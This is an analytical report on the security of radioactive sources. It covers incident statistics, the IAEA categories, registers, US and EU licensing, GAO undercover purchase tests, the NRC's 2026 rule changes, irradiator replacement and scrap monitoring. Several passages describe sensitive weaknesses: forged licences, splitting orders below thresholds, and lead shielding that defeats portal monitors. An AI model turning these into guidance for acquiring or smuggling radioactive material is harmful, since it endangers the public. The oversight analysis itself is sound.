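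Police have named a director of the steel company as a suspect, according to Kontan's *Chinese Executive Identified as Suspect in Indonesia's Caesium-137 Contamination Case*. They accuse the company of breaking environmental laws on storage and disposal, but this does not establish who originally owned the caesium.

Records may not show where the caesium-137 came from. Indonesia's database of radioactive sources covers only material from 2010 onwards, according to slides dated 11 December 2025 on the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's website (JAEA, 2025). Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so a source made in 2000 would be missing from the database but would still have had 56% of its activity in 2025. The investigation was still under way when the slides were written. In July 2026, ANVS reported that the contamination probably began at a metal smelter on the estate, but its account did not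 identify a device or an earlier owner.

### How often sources go missing

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that people have lost, stolen, smuggled, dumped or found. It has 145 participating states and recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The IAEA divides these incidents into three groups by intent.

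| Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unknown, because the state gave too little information | 1,120 | 24% |
| Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Most incidents in the last group involved unauthorised disposal or shipment, or the discovery of uncontrolled sources, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium accounted for only 14% of all incidents, and reports of it have been declining. The IAEA describes most trafficking as opportunistic and poorly planned, although a few recent cases appeared more organised.

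The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55% of them took place during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the stolen material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport cases and gives a figure of "about 400 incidents". That must be the total number of transport thefts, since 55% of 730 is about 400, so the material is still missing in around 240 cases.

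These thefts are rare compared with the number of shipments. The 400 thefts reported over 33 years average about 12 a year, and the IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material take place each year. At the present volume, that would be fewer than one reported theft per million shipments.

Most stolen sources are also fairly weak. Of the 20 thefts reported for 2024, 18 involved industrial sources in the two least dangerous of the IAEA's five categories, according to a Japanese summary by JAEA. Ten of these sources were still missing. The other two thefts involved more dangerous sources, and the authorities recovered both.

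States report to the database voluntarily, so it cannot show how many sources go missing worldwide. Only 34 of the 145 states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had no incidents, failed to detect them, or chosen not to report them. American figures suggest that the database misses many incidents. It has recorded around 180 a year worldwide since 2007, yet American licensees alone reported an average of 375 lost or stolen sources a year in the IAEA's 2004 figures. The periods differ and many of the American sources were very weak, but a complete worldwide count should be higher than the count for one country.

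Changes from year to year can also be misleading. The total rose from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents. An earlier increase, in 2006 and 2007, occurred because one state changed how it reported incidents. Better detection can raise the figures too. When reports of contaminated manufactured goods increased in 2024, the IAEA (2025) took this as a sign both that some countries were failing to prevent illegal disposal and that detectors were working.

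Outsiders cannot easily check the entries, because only participating states have full access. They can only make their own count from public reports. A database compiled this way by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) lists 325 incidents in 38 countries in 2013 and 2014. That is about 160 a year, close to the IAEA's average, but the two databases may contain quite different incidents.

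Voluntary reports probably also overstate the share of losses that happen in transport, because a driver notices when a vehicle disappears. By contrast, nobody reported the Goiânia machine missing, because the people responsible for it had already left it behind.

### Why disused sources are the weak point

A clinic has good reason to look after a machine it uses every day, but a disused machine takes up space and brings in no money, and the owner may have to pay someone to take it away. KSE would have had to pay the Thai regulator to collect its three machines, but could leave them in its parent company's car park for free. The IAEA (2006) called improper management of disused sources the root cause of one accident, in which people dismantled sources after an unauthorised sale.

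A machine can still be worth dismantling for scrap. The men in Samut Prakarn separated theirs into 40 kg of stainless steel and 72 kg of lead, which they could sell. The most saleable part was the lead, which had shielded people from the source's radiation.

Warning signs did little to stop people from handling the sources. After the Samut Prakarn accident, the IAEA called for a review of the trefoil radiation symbol and suggested that the most dangerous sources might need a symbol people could understand without training. It also wanted written warnings in the local language.

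Doctors can miss the danger too, because the early symptoms of radiation sickness resemble those of common illnesses. According to the IAEA's Goiânia report, doctors have mistaken radiation injuries for insect bites, snake bites and viral infections. Confirming that radiation was responsible took 16 days from the first vomiting in Goiânia and 17 days from the opening of the machine in Samut Prakarn. During that time the sources injured people outside the scrap trade, including a child in Goiânia and the junkyard owner's elderly mother in Samut Prakarn.

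Regulators had opportunities to intervene earlier. The Goiânia machine was abandoned for almost two years before anyone opened it, and the Bangkok one had been out of use for about six. Both countries had laws requiring holders to report such changes, and the IAEA thought Thailand's should have been adequate if the authorities had fully enforced them. However, Brazil's regulator did not know the clinic had left its machine behind, and Thailand's regulator knew about unlicensed sources but lacked the staff to follow up.

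## Do categories, registers and licences keep sources under control?

American licensees had two million devices in the early 2000s, too many for any regulator to watch closely. Regulators therefore rank sources by danger and concentrate on the strongest. Holders need a licence, and for the strongest sources the regulator also keeps a register, a record of who holds which item. In the United States this gives fairly good control over strong sources in regular use. Control is much weaker for sources just below the register's cut-off, and investigators working for Congress have three times used fake companies to order dangerous amounts of radioactive material.

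### Ranking sources by danger

The same activity, measured in decays per second, does far more damage with some radioactive materials than with others. The IAEA therefore divides a source's activity (A) by a D value for its material. The D value is the activity at which a source of that material could kill or permanently injure someone if nobody had it under control. A source with an A/D ratio of 1 or more counts as dangerous.

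The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) explains where the D values come from. The agency calculated two figures for each material and used the lower one as the D value. The first figure is for an unshielded source that someone carries in the hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, or that lies in a room with people for days or weeks. The second is for material that a fire or explosion has scattered, so that people breathe it in, swallow it or get it on their skin.

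The D-value, the activity at which a radioactive source is considered dangerous, is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 2,000 TBq for tritium, a form of hydrogen that gives off very weak radiation. Per becquerel, cobalt-60 therefore counts as more than 60,000 times as dangerous as tritium.

The ratio places each source in one of five categories.

| Category | A/D ratio | Typical sources | Danger to someone close to the unshielded source |
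|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Sterilisation plants, blood irradiators, beam therapy machines | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Weld inspection devices, high-dose temporary cancer implants | Could be fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Stronger industrial gauges, oil-well survey tools | Could injure permanently within hours, but death is unlikely |
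| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Moisture gauges, weaker industrial gauges | Permanent injury is very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | Permanent cancer implants, some laboratory instruments | No permanent injury |

The cut-off at 1 follows from the definition of D. The IAEA chose 10 because a source of that strength can threaten someone's life fairly quickly. The cut-offs at 1,000 and 0.01 are based on experience and professional judgement. Without the cut-off at 1,000, the large nuclear batteries that power equipment in remote places would share a category with much weaker cancer implants. The last column excludes cancers that appear years later.

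The caesium source that killed four people in Goiânia had an activity of 50.9 TBq, which gives a ratio in Category 2:

50.9 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 509

The cobalt source in Samut Prakarn had decayed to 15.7 TBq by the time it killed three people:

15.7 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 523

The two ratios were almost the same and the death tolls were similar, even though the activities differed. The ratio was therefore a better guide to the danger here than the activity was, but two accidents don't prove much, since the deaths also depended on who handled the metal and for how long.

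Both machines belong in Category 1 because of their use. The IAEA starts with the ratio, then considers how people use the source and its history of accidents. It puts all beam therapy machines in Category 1, although a typical caesium one has a ratio of only about 190. It also puts nuclear batteries there, partly because they often stand unattended. The adjustment can also lower a source's category. A typical americium-beryllium source for surveying oil wells is in Category 3 despite its ratio of 12.

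Sources also move down the scale as they decay. The Thai source had a ratio of about 6,500 when it was new in 1981. That ratio would have dropped below 1,000 after about 14 years and below 1 after about 67 years. The Goiânia source would have taken about 270 years to drop below 1. A source may therefore have to stay on a register for longer than its holder stays in business.

The categories do not account for cleanup costs. The IAEA left out economic harm because there was no method for comparing it between countries, but an accident with even a weak source can be very expensive. In 2019 an accident at the University of Washington involving about one curie (0.037 TBq) of caesium-137 cost $156 million, according to *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The source's ratio was about 0.4, putting it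 in Category 4, which the IAEA describes as unlikely to be dangerous.

### The international code of conduct

The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* sets out what governments should do about sources in Categories 1 to 3. The agency's board approved it in September 2003. It is not legally binding, but 153 states have written to the IAEA to express political support for it, according to a page with a status list from August 2025.

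Under the code, each state should keep a national register that includes at least Categories 1 and 2. States should also try to use similar formats so that they can exchange information more easily. The IAEA guide suggests that regulators consider adding Category 3, because those sources can also cause severe injuries, and leaves the decision on Categories 4 and 5 to each country.

Under the code, the exporting state should also notify the importing state before a Category 1 or 2 source leaves the country and, where appropriate, get its consent. The exporting state should make sure, as far as practicable, that the buyer has permission to hold the source and that the importing state has the staff, laws and equipment to manage it. The code allows an exception in unusual circumstances.

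A government can support the code without having a complete register, and the IAEA cannot force it to build one. Even a working register may have large gaps, as Indonesia's does for sources from before 2010.

### How the United States tracks a source

Suppose an American manufacturer makes a cobalt-60 source for a hospital. It enters the source in the National Source Tracking System, which the NRC launched in January 2009. The entry gives the isotope, activity, manufacturer, date of manufacture, model, serial number and address. The manufacturer reports shipping the source and the hospital reports receiving it, each by the end of the next business day.

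When the hospital replaces the source some years later, it reports sending the old one away, and the company that dismantles or disposes of it reports doing so. Federal regulations also require holders to check the system's records against their actual stock every January.

The system records transfers between licensees but does not track the lorry in transit. If someone steals a source on the road, the system will show a shipment with no arrival, but the driver will usually have raised the alarm by then.

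The NRC shares licensing with the "agreement states", which regulate most radioactive material within their own borders. There were 39 in 2022 and there are now 40. A licensing database, in use since 2012, stores their licences and the NRC's. A verification system added in 2013 combines the licences with the tracking data, so a seller can check whether a buyer is allowed to have a particular source.

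This check is not fully automatic. A computer would have to compare the buyer's current holdings with its licence limits, and GAO reports that NRC officials consider the licences too complex for that.

Anyone selling a Category 1 or 2 quantity must check the buyer's licence through the verification system or with the regulator. For Category 3, the seller can instead ask the buyer for a copy of the licence. The licensing database is also incomplete for Category 3, because 30 of the 39 agreement states were not entering those licences in 2022.

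The tracking system leaves out Category 3 sources. NRC staff studied adding them for years and recommended it in 2009, but the commissioners split two to two, so the rule did not pass. The system's coverage matches the minimum in the IAEA code, and the NRC regards only Categories 1 and 2 as "risk-significant".

Leaving out the weaker sources also keeps the number of holders manageable. About 960 licensees have Category 1 or 2 material, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). That is less than 1% of the roughly 150,000 licensees the country had in the early 2000s. These hospitals, manufacturers and other holders, together with the rest of the industry, account for about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities.

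### The European Union's rules

The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. Its radiation protection directive, Directive 2013/59/Euratom, has special rules for "high-activity sealed sources". The threshold for each material is its D value, so the rules cover Category 3 as well as Categories 1 and 2. A caesium gauge that measures the level in a tank typically has an activity of about 0.19 TBq, which is 1.9 times the D value. The EU therefore counts it as a high-activity source, but the American tracking system does not include it.

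Holders must keep a record of each high-activity source and send the national authority a copy when they acquire the source, when the details change and when they pass it on. They must also check regularly that the source is still there and in good condition. Before transferring a source, they must confirm that the new holder has permission to have it. Each member state also keeps records of holders and sources.

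The directive also bars member states from licensing a high-activity source until the applicant has arranged for somebody to take it back, store it or dispose of it. The applicant must also provide a financial security, or something equivalent, that will pay for this even if the holder goes bankrupt or closes. Member states need a separate way to pay for recovering orphan sources.

Such a rule might have helped the Bangkok hospital whose old therapy machine ended up in a junkyard. Money set aside in 1981 could have paid for safe storage when the hospital retired the machine in 1994, but only if the sum was enough at 1994 prices and somebody made sure the hospital used it.

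### Three undercover tests

GAO has tested three times whether a company with no legitimate use for radioactive material could order some.

In a test it reported in 2007, GAO set up fictitious companies and obtained a genuine NRC licence for one of them. Its investigators altered the licence and used it to get sellers to agree to supply devices that together contained a dangerous quantity of material. The NRC has since told its own offices and the agreement states to visit unfamiliar applicants before licensing them.

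GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test of these visits. Investigators set up three fictitious companies, two in agreement states and one in a state where the NRC issues licences. They rented empty premises for each company and did not try to make the premises look like a working business. Each company applied for a licence to have a Category 3 source just below the Category 2 threshold.

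Two of the three applications failed because officials looked closely at the company during the visit. The third company got a licence after the official accepted its assurances. The investigators altered this licence too, and got sellers to commit to supplying several Category 3 quantities, which together made up a Category 2 quantity of material that would be attractive for a dirty bomb.

Combining small orders in this way exploits a weakness in any system with a threshold. To find the category of several sources together, the IAEA guide adds up their ratios:

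combined ratio = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ + …

Take 32 curies of americium-beryllium, which is 1.18 TBq. The D value is 0.06 TBq:

1.18 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 20

A single purchase of this amount is Category 2, so the seller must check the licence with the regulator or through the verification system. Half that amount has a ratio of about 9.9, which is just inside Category 3. Two sellers could each supply half without making that check, and the tracking system would record neither sale.

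Checking licences would not completely solve this. If a company uses a genuine licence for 16 curies to buy from two sellers, both can confirm that the licence is valid. The regulator will notice that the two purchases together exceed the limit only if it knows about the first sale when the second seller calls. To address both problems, GAO recommended in 2016 that sellers confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator and that the NRC add Category 3 sources to the tracking system.

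For the 2022 report, the investigators set up shell companies and gave two American sellers a forged licence instead of applying for a real one. They ordered a Category 3 quantity from each seller, and both sent an invoice, took payment and shipped the material. The investigators refused the packages on delivery, so the material never left the control of the shippers and sellers. They did not try to buy Category 1 or 2 quantities, because the sellers would have had to verify the licence.

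GAO also tried to buy material abroad to test the US customs service. One foreign seller contacted the state regulator to check the licence, although US rules did not require this and the seller stood to lose the sale. The regulator realised the licence was forged and called the FBI, which contacted GAO.

These attempts are too few to show how often a real criminal would succeed. But the 2022 purchases did not depend on the American sellers being careless, because the rules let them rely on a copy of a licence supplied by the buyer. In the 2016 test, the weakness was different. The rules required a visit, but one of the three officials did not look carefully enough.

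Customs has had similar trouble putting rules into practice. In 2006 GAO investigators used a fraudulent licence to bring radioactive material into the United States. Customs then changed its procedures, but GAO found in 2008 and again in 2018 that officers were not applying the changes properly.

### The regulator's reply

The NRC agreed in 2022 that sellers should verify Category 3 licences with the regulator, but it refused to require this immediately. Its executive director for operations, Daniel Dorman, argued that GAO had focused on what a dirty bomb could do without properly considering how likely one was. The NRC also had to consider existing protections and the effect of new rules on people who use radioactive material for good purposes. Dorman pointed to a task force of 14 federal agencies, which had found no significant gaps that the agencies were not already addressing.

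GAO and the NRC also disagree about which harms to count. The NRC considers prompt deaths and injuries from radiation, which are unlikely even with much more than a Category 3 quantity. GAO also counts the effects of evacuating and cleaning up a district. In 2019 it concluded that a dirty bomb with a Category 3 quantity could cause hundreds of deaths from the evacuation and billions of dollars in damage. It recommended that the NRC consider social and economic effects, and the NRC declined.

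The cleanup at the University of Washington supports GAO's view that weak sources can be very costly. The NRC has a point about likelihood, since nobody had set off a dirty bomb when the National Academies reported in 2021. But the disputed measure was cheap, since sellers would only have to phone the regulator before a Category 3 sale. NRC officials told GAO they had the authority to order this, and the foreign seller had already shown that such an enquiry could work.

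The NRC chose its normal rulemaking process, which includes public comment. In March 2024 the commissioners again split two to two, so the proposal to verify Category 3 licences did not pass. According to GAO, the NRC had taken no further action on it as of March 2026. Over 15 years, tied votes blocked both the tracking of Category 3 sources and the verification of Category 3 licences.

In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, including questions about their security, and GAO considers its recommendation on this settled. The NRC is also developing licences with security features such as QR codes. It postponed this work in favour of improvements to the verification system and now expects to finish in early 2027.

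### The 2026 proposal to relax security

In April 2026 the NRC proposed to relax some of the security rules for Categories 1 and 2, in response to a May 2025 executive order requiring it to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC estimates that the changes would save about $111.7 million over ten years, before discounting. Six of the changes account for nearly all of the savings.

| Present requirement | Proposed change | Estimated saving over ten years |
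|---|---|---:|
| Refresher security training every year | Every three years | $70.9 million |
| Weekly check that Category 2 material is present | Remove | $32.1 million |
| New background investigation of staff every ten years | Remove | $5.4 million |
| Maintenance and testing programme for security equipment | Remove | $1.7 million |
| Coordination with local police every year | Every three years | $1.2 million |
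| Device to disable vehicles that carry sources | Accept removal of the key | $0.5 million |

Holders would still have to repeat the training after a significant change to their security programme, and talk to the police again if a change made theft or sabotage easier.

The estimate for weekly checks assumes that a manager at each of about 700 licensees spends an hour a week on them, at $88.10 an hour:

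700 × 52 × $88.10 ≈ $3.2 million a year

That is about $4,600 a year for each licensee. The weekly check was meant to limit how long theft or misuse by an employee could go unnoticed. The NRC argues that many Category 2 sources, such as weld inspection devices, are used daily, so workers would soon notice if one was missing. Licensees would still have to detect and respond to unauthorised access.

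This argument is reasonable for a device that is taken out on a job every morning, but less convincing for one that has been in a storeroom for six months. The accidents in Brazil and Thailand involved machines that nobody was using. The NRC could have kept the weekly check for idle sources and dropped it for those in daily use, preserving part of the saving.

Ending the maintenance and testing programme would save each licensee only about $176 a year, since the NRC assumes the work takes two hours. The NRC reasons that licensees must have working alarms anyway, and would notice a fault in normal use and fix it. The broken cameras at the Y-12 uranium complex are a counterexample to this.

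The NRC also says that the background investigations required every ten years have never led a licensee to withdraw someone's access. This is useful evidence, but the requirement dates only from 2013, so most staff can have had no more than one or two investigations. The evidence also cannot show whether the prospect of an investigation discourages anyone.

The NRC's calculation includes no cost for additional thefts or losses, because the agency expects security to remain adequate. A single incident as expensive as the University of Washington accident would cost more than the changes would save in ten years, although that accident was not a theft and these rules might not have prevented it.

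In *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security*, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, supports most of the proposal but wants to keep the yearly training and the yearly coordination with police. It points out that fire crews, ambulance staff and federal agencies would also respond to an incident, and that they could not learn what they need to know about radiation while responding.

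The institute would also keep a simpler version of the backup communications requirement, which the NRC wants to remove. It accepts ending the ten-yearly investigations if inspectors check a random sample of staff instead. It wants the NRC to explain what would count as evidence that security equipment works once the weekly checks and the testing programme are gone.

The comment period closed on 11 May 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final rule.

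### What registers catch and miss

A register is most useful when two people must report the same event, such as a transfer that both the sender and the recipient report. If only one report comes in, the regulator knows which source to look for and who had it last. A check with the regulator can also stop a buyer with a forged licence, as the foreign seller's enquiry did.

Regular reports from holders can reveal an abandoned source if someone follows up on missing reports. The American stock check every January could serve the same purpose as the postcards the IAEA suggested after the Goiânia accident. Such reporting would not reveal an abandoned source if the holder sent a false report copied from the previous year.

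Knowing where a source is does not help if the regulator cannot act. Thailand's regulator already knew that the company storing the Bangkok machine had unlicensed sources, so it would have learned little from better records. It could, however, have learned of the sale if the hospital had reported it.

Theft by employees is another weak point, because the employer's licence and records can be in order. In April 2019 an Arizona technician took three iridium-192 weld inspection devices from his workplace. According to a court filing cited by GAO, he intended to release the material at a nearby shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. A register would have kept showing the devices at the employer's address until somebody noticed and reported them missing. Alarms and physical checks are the main protection against this kind of theft. The weekly check that the NRC wants to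 drop applies to Category 2 material, which includes most weld inspection sources.

Registers also miss sources that predate them or are too weak to be included. These are often the hardest to deal with, because the original holder may no longer exist and nobody else has a duty to report them. Adding Category 3 to the American system would close the gap that GAO used, but it would not help find a gauge left in a closed factory before the system began.

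## What do replacement, take-back and detection add?

Unregistered gauges can end up in scrapyards, and radioactive sources can be stolen even from hospitals with perfect records. Replacing a source with a machine that doesn't need one removes both problems, but this works only for some uses. For the rest, governments can make it easier to return unwanted sources and can check scrap metal and cargo for lost ones.

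### Replacing caesium

Hospitals irradiate donated blood because its white cells can attack the recipient, a condition called graft-versus-host disease. The radiation damages the white cells' DNA so they cannot multiply. The usual dose is about 25 grays, at least four times the estimated doses that killed people in Goiânia. Red blood cells, which have no nucleus, mostly survive the radiation.

Many of the machines that do this contain caesium chloride, the soluble salt in the Goiânia source. If the capsule breaks, the powder scatters and water carries the caesium into soil, drains and the pores of concrete, so a cleanup crew may have to remove the whole surface. With a solid cobalt source like the one in Samut Prakarn, the crew only has to pick up the metal.

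Manufacturers can also bind caesium into glass or a ceramic, which dissolves far more slowly. But these forms hold less caesium in the same space, which makes it harder to build a strong source. They are no safer to stand beside, since they emit the same gamma rays.

An X-ray irradiator contains no radioactive material to steal or scatter. It produces X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, and the radiation stops when the machine is off. However, it needs electricity, cooling and regular maintenance, while a caesium source gives off radiation for decades on its own.

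France and Norway replaced their caesium blood irradiators in the 2010s, which shows that a national blood service can manage without them. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, has offered hospitals and universities incentives to switch since 2014 through its Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project, according to Nuclear News' *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026).

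By September 2024, the US replacement programme had replaced about 235 caesium blood irradiators, according to UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer*. By February 2026, 94% of the country's caesium blood irradiators had been removed or were under contract for removal, according to NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026). Some of those under contract may still have been in hospitals. Congress aims to have them all removed by the end of 2027, but participation is voluntary, so hospitals can choose to keep theirs.

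In July 2026, North Dakota became the 14th state or territory without high-risk quantities of caesium-137 (NNSA, 2026). NNSA also removed the last caesium blood irradiator from Lebanon in May (NNSA, 2026).

Research laboratories have been slower to switch. By July 2025, 75% of all self-shielded caesium irradiators had been removed or were under contract, according to slides from NNSA's Office of Radiological Security (2025). The share for blood irradiators alone had reached 82% ten months earlier. One difficulty is that the X-rays have lower energy than caesium's gamma rays and penetrate less evenly, so a laboratory may have to repeat old measurements before comparing new results with them.

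The National Academies found in 2021 that industry had made less progress than medicine in replacing radioactive sources. A weld inspector on a remote pipeline may have no power for an X-ray machine. Oil-well surveyors use neutrons from americium-beryllium sources, and any replacement has to produce readings they can compare with decades of earlier ones. Cancer clinics with unreliable electricity face a similar problem, because the usual substitute for a cobalt therapy machine is an accelerator, which needs steady power and skilled engineers. Removing the cobalt machine before the clinic can run an accelerator would leave patients without treatment.

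Even a well-equipped institution can face a gap between giving up its old machines and receiving new ones. The University of Connecticut gave up four caesium irradiators some months before their X-ray replacements were due, according to *UConn removes cesium source irradiators, X-ray replacements to come in months* (The Daily Campus, 2025). A hospital in that position would need a second machine or a neighbour willing to irradiate its blood. The university still expects to save millions of dollars, but such a switch is cheap for the holder partly because the federal government pays for the removal.

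### Taking unwanted sources back

Disposing of a strong source legally can cost far more than the metal around it is worth. Spain's state radioactive waste company, Enresa, charges holders by the type of source. Its fees, last updated in 2011, are listed in its *Especificaciones técnico-administrativas de aceptación de residuos radiactivos existentes en instalaciones y actividades* (2015).

| What the holder hands over | Fee |
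|---|---:|
| Weaker source, up to 20 litres with its container | €310 |
| Weaker source, 20 to 80 litres with its container | €576 |
| Strong caesium-137 source, up to 80 litres | €2,400 |
| Strong cobalt-60 source, over 80 litres | €27,000 |
| The same, if the head of the machine must be dismantled | €39,600 |

The scrap collectors in Samut Prakarn got 112 kg of lead and steel from their cobalt therapy machine. At an assumed price of €2 a kilogram, that metal would sell for €224. A clinic that paid the highest Spanish fee would be almost €40,000 worse off than one that sold its machine for scrap. A clinic can also put off the decision by locking the machine in a room, which costs nothing until the building changes hands.

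A return-to-supplier clause in the sales contract deals with this by committing the manufacturer to take the source back when the buyer has finished with it. This makes sense because the manufacturer already has a licence, shielded storage and trained staff, and may be able to reuse the material. But the promise has to last as long as the source does, and by then the manufacturer may have lost interest, as apparently happened with the Bangkok hospital's machine.

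Governments of exporting countries can help where a company will not or cannot take a source back. The IAEA's *Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, the proceedings of a 2013 conference, includes papers on France's policy of repatriating sources and on the return to India of irradiators it had exported.

With a disposal deposit, the buyer pays the expected cost of disposal when the source arrives and gets the money back, with interest, after returning the source. The EU's financial security rules ensure that somebody can pay for disposal, but a refundable deposit also gives the holder a reason to return the source. A clinic that would get €40,000 back would be much less likely to forget about an old machine.

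The deposit has to keep up with disposal costs, though. If those costs rise by 3% a year, they double in about 24 years, and a deposit that earned no interest would then cover only half the bill. The deposit also ties up money that a small clinic might need for other equipment, which could put some clinics off buying a therapy machine.

The United States' Off-Site Source Recovery Program has collected unwanted sources since 1997. Holders can register a source for free collection, but registration does not guarantee it. Planning a removal takes months or years because it involves state regulators, police and national laboratories. By the end of 2025, NNSA had removed 800 devices under its programmes, 68 of them that year.

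Free collection removes the financial reason to abandon a source, but it moves the cost to taxpayers and weakens the case for making manufacturers and buyers plan for disposal. A deposit is fairer for new sources, but public money is often the only realistic option for old ones, whose makers may have closed and whose owners never paid a deposit.

Some institutions hold these old sources without a licence. In 2025 Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, reported on 22 requests from hospitals, universities and other institutions to hand over stray material to Enresa. In 14 cases the institution was not licensed as a radioactive facility. A university that finds a forgotten source needs a way to give it up without first becoming a licensed holder, or it may be tempted not to report it.

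### Finding sources in scrap and cargo

A radiation portal monitor is an arch or pair of pillars that lorries drive through. Its detectors contain a material that gives off flashes of light when radiation hits it. Electronics count the flashes and sound an alarm if the count is too far above the normal background. Staff then isolate the lorry and search the load with handheld instruments.

Shielding defeats the monitor by absorbing the radiation before it reaches the detectors. About 0.65 cm of lead halves the gamma rays from caesium-137, so the fraction that gets through a thickness of x centimetres is roughly:

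½^(x ÷ 0.65)

About a thousandth of the radiation from a source gets through 6.5 cm of lead. The IAEA's *Draft Code of Conduct on the Transboundary Movement of Radioactive Material* acknowledges that other scrap in the load also absorbs some radiation. A strong source still inside its container can therefore pass the radiation detector at the gate unnoticed before a shredder or furnace breaks the container open.

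Sometimes the first warning comes from another country. In 2011 a steelworks in La Louvière, Belgium, melted a caesium source of about 1.5 billion becquerels. The Belgian regulator learned of it after a portal monitor at a French site flagged a lorry from the works, according to the Laka Foundation's *Melting of Orphan Source*. The source's A/D ratio was about 0.015, near the bottom of Category 4. Dutch Customs similarly gave the first warning of the contamination from Cikande.

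### The Acerinox accident

On 30 May 1998 the Acerinox steelworks near Algeciras, in southern Spain, melted a caesium-137 source. The company suspected a problem on 2 June but did not tell the regulator until 9 June because it wanted to confirm the problem first. Three days later the regulator heard that France and Italy had measured slightly raised levels of caesium in the air. The regulator's chairman, Juan Manuel Kindelán, gave this account to parliament a month after the accident (Congreso de los Diputados, 1998).

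By then lorries had taken contaminated furnace dust to two other plants. Health workers examined 376 people and found traces of caesium in six, with the highest dose about 1/200 of the annual limit for the public. The damage was mainly economic, with the cleanup, lost production and waste storage costing more than $25 million. Kindelán expected decontamination of the steelworks to take about three weeks, but Gil reports in *The Spanish System for the Radiological Surveillance and Control of Scrap* that the final work was still going on in March 2000.

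Acerinox already had radiation monitors at its gates. Kindelán testified that the one on the port side, where foreign scrap came in, was out of use from 25 May to 2 June. Nuclear Engineering International instead wrote at the time that the plant had probably screened the scrap but the source was still in its shielding. Both explanations could be partly true, since even a working monitor might have missed a shielded source.

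Kindelán ruled out a Spanish source partly because domestic scrap came through the other gate. That reasoning holds only if the monitor there would have detected the source. The plant's records were better evidence, because they showed that all the scrap melted that day was foreign. Gil thought the source had probably come from the United States.

### Spain's agreement with its steel industry

In November 1999 the Spanish government, the regulator, Enresa and the steel and recycling associations signed a voluntary agreement, which trade unions and other metal industries later joined. The English text appears in UNECE's *Spanish Protocol for Collaboration on Monitoring Radiation of Metallic Materials* (2006).

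A company that joins installs detectors, trains its staff and asks foreign suppliers for a certificate showing that they have checked the scrap. When it finds something radioactive, it isolates the object, has a specialist measure it, and tells CSN. Enresa then takes it away under a standing authorisation, so the company need not apply for permission each time. If a source has already gone into the furnace, the company must stop the affected work, hold back its products and warn customers.

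Who pays depends on where the metal came from. Enresa covers the cost if the source came from Spain and fits in one 220-litre drum. For foreign material, the company can send it back or pay Enresa about €2,470 a drum, which it may try to recover from the supplier.

The fee makes honest reporting slightly expensive, but a melted source costs far more. Enresa charges €11,227.80 per cubic metre when an accident produces 200 cubic metres of waste or more. The smallest such accident would therefore cost:

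200 × €11,227.80 ≈ €2.25 million

That is about 900 times the fee for a single drum, before counting lost production. A steelworks therefore has good reason to run its monitors properly, but a small dealer that only resells scrap has less, because it does not own the furnace.

American scrapyards have faced a harsher version of this problem. According to *The Radioactive Scrap Threat*, an article from the US scrap industry's trade association, ISRI, a yard that finds a source and can't trace the licensee must pay for disposal. The article calls this "lose-lose", since missing the source could be catastrophic. The US Environmental Protection Agency says a yard can sometimes return the whole load to where it came from under a special transport permit. This protects the yard but sends the source back to a place that has already failed to notice it or to deal with it.

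A reward for reporting would encourage more finds, but it could tempt people to plant or steal sources. Free collection avoids that risk and means the finder doesn't face a bill. The IAEA's draft code supports encouraging scrap companies to report, and notes that the radioactive material usually arrived without their consent.

Spain's royal decree *Real Decreto 451/2020* (BOE, 2020) has since made parts of the agreement compulsory. Steelworks and large scrap plants must have both portal monitors and handheld detectors, and importers must obtain a radiation certificate for scrap from outside the EU. The last known holder of an orphan source pays for dealing with it. If nobody can identify that holder, the operator or owner of the site where the source turned up generally pays, unless other arrangements such as the 1999 agreement cover it. This still penalises sites outside the agreement for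 finding a source.

### How much the monitors find

Spanish companies reported radioactivity in metal 2,384 times between 1998 and the end of 2025, including 58 times in 2025, according to CSN. The seven ports under a separate agreement reported five finds that year.

About half of these finds were metal contaminated with natural radioactivity, mostly from ore processing and from oil and gas production, rather than lost sources (Ortiz and Carboneras, 2024). Most of the actual sources were weak. CSN's *Protocolo sobre vigilancia radiológica de materiales metálicos* puts 81.6% of those found up to the end of 2013 in Category 5, 17.9% in Category 4 and only 0.5% in Category 3. None was in Category 1 or 2, which include the sources in Goiânia and Samut Prakarn.

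The monitors occasionally find something more serious. An alarm at a steelworks in Seville stopped a lorry of Moroccan scrap containing a damaged, unlabelled industrial gauge, according to Fenix Insight. Its caesium source had an estimated activity of 0.1 TBq, the level at which the IAEA considers caesium-137 dangerous.

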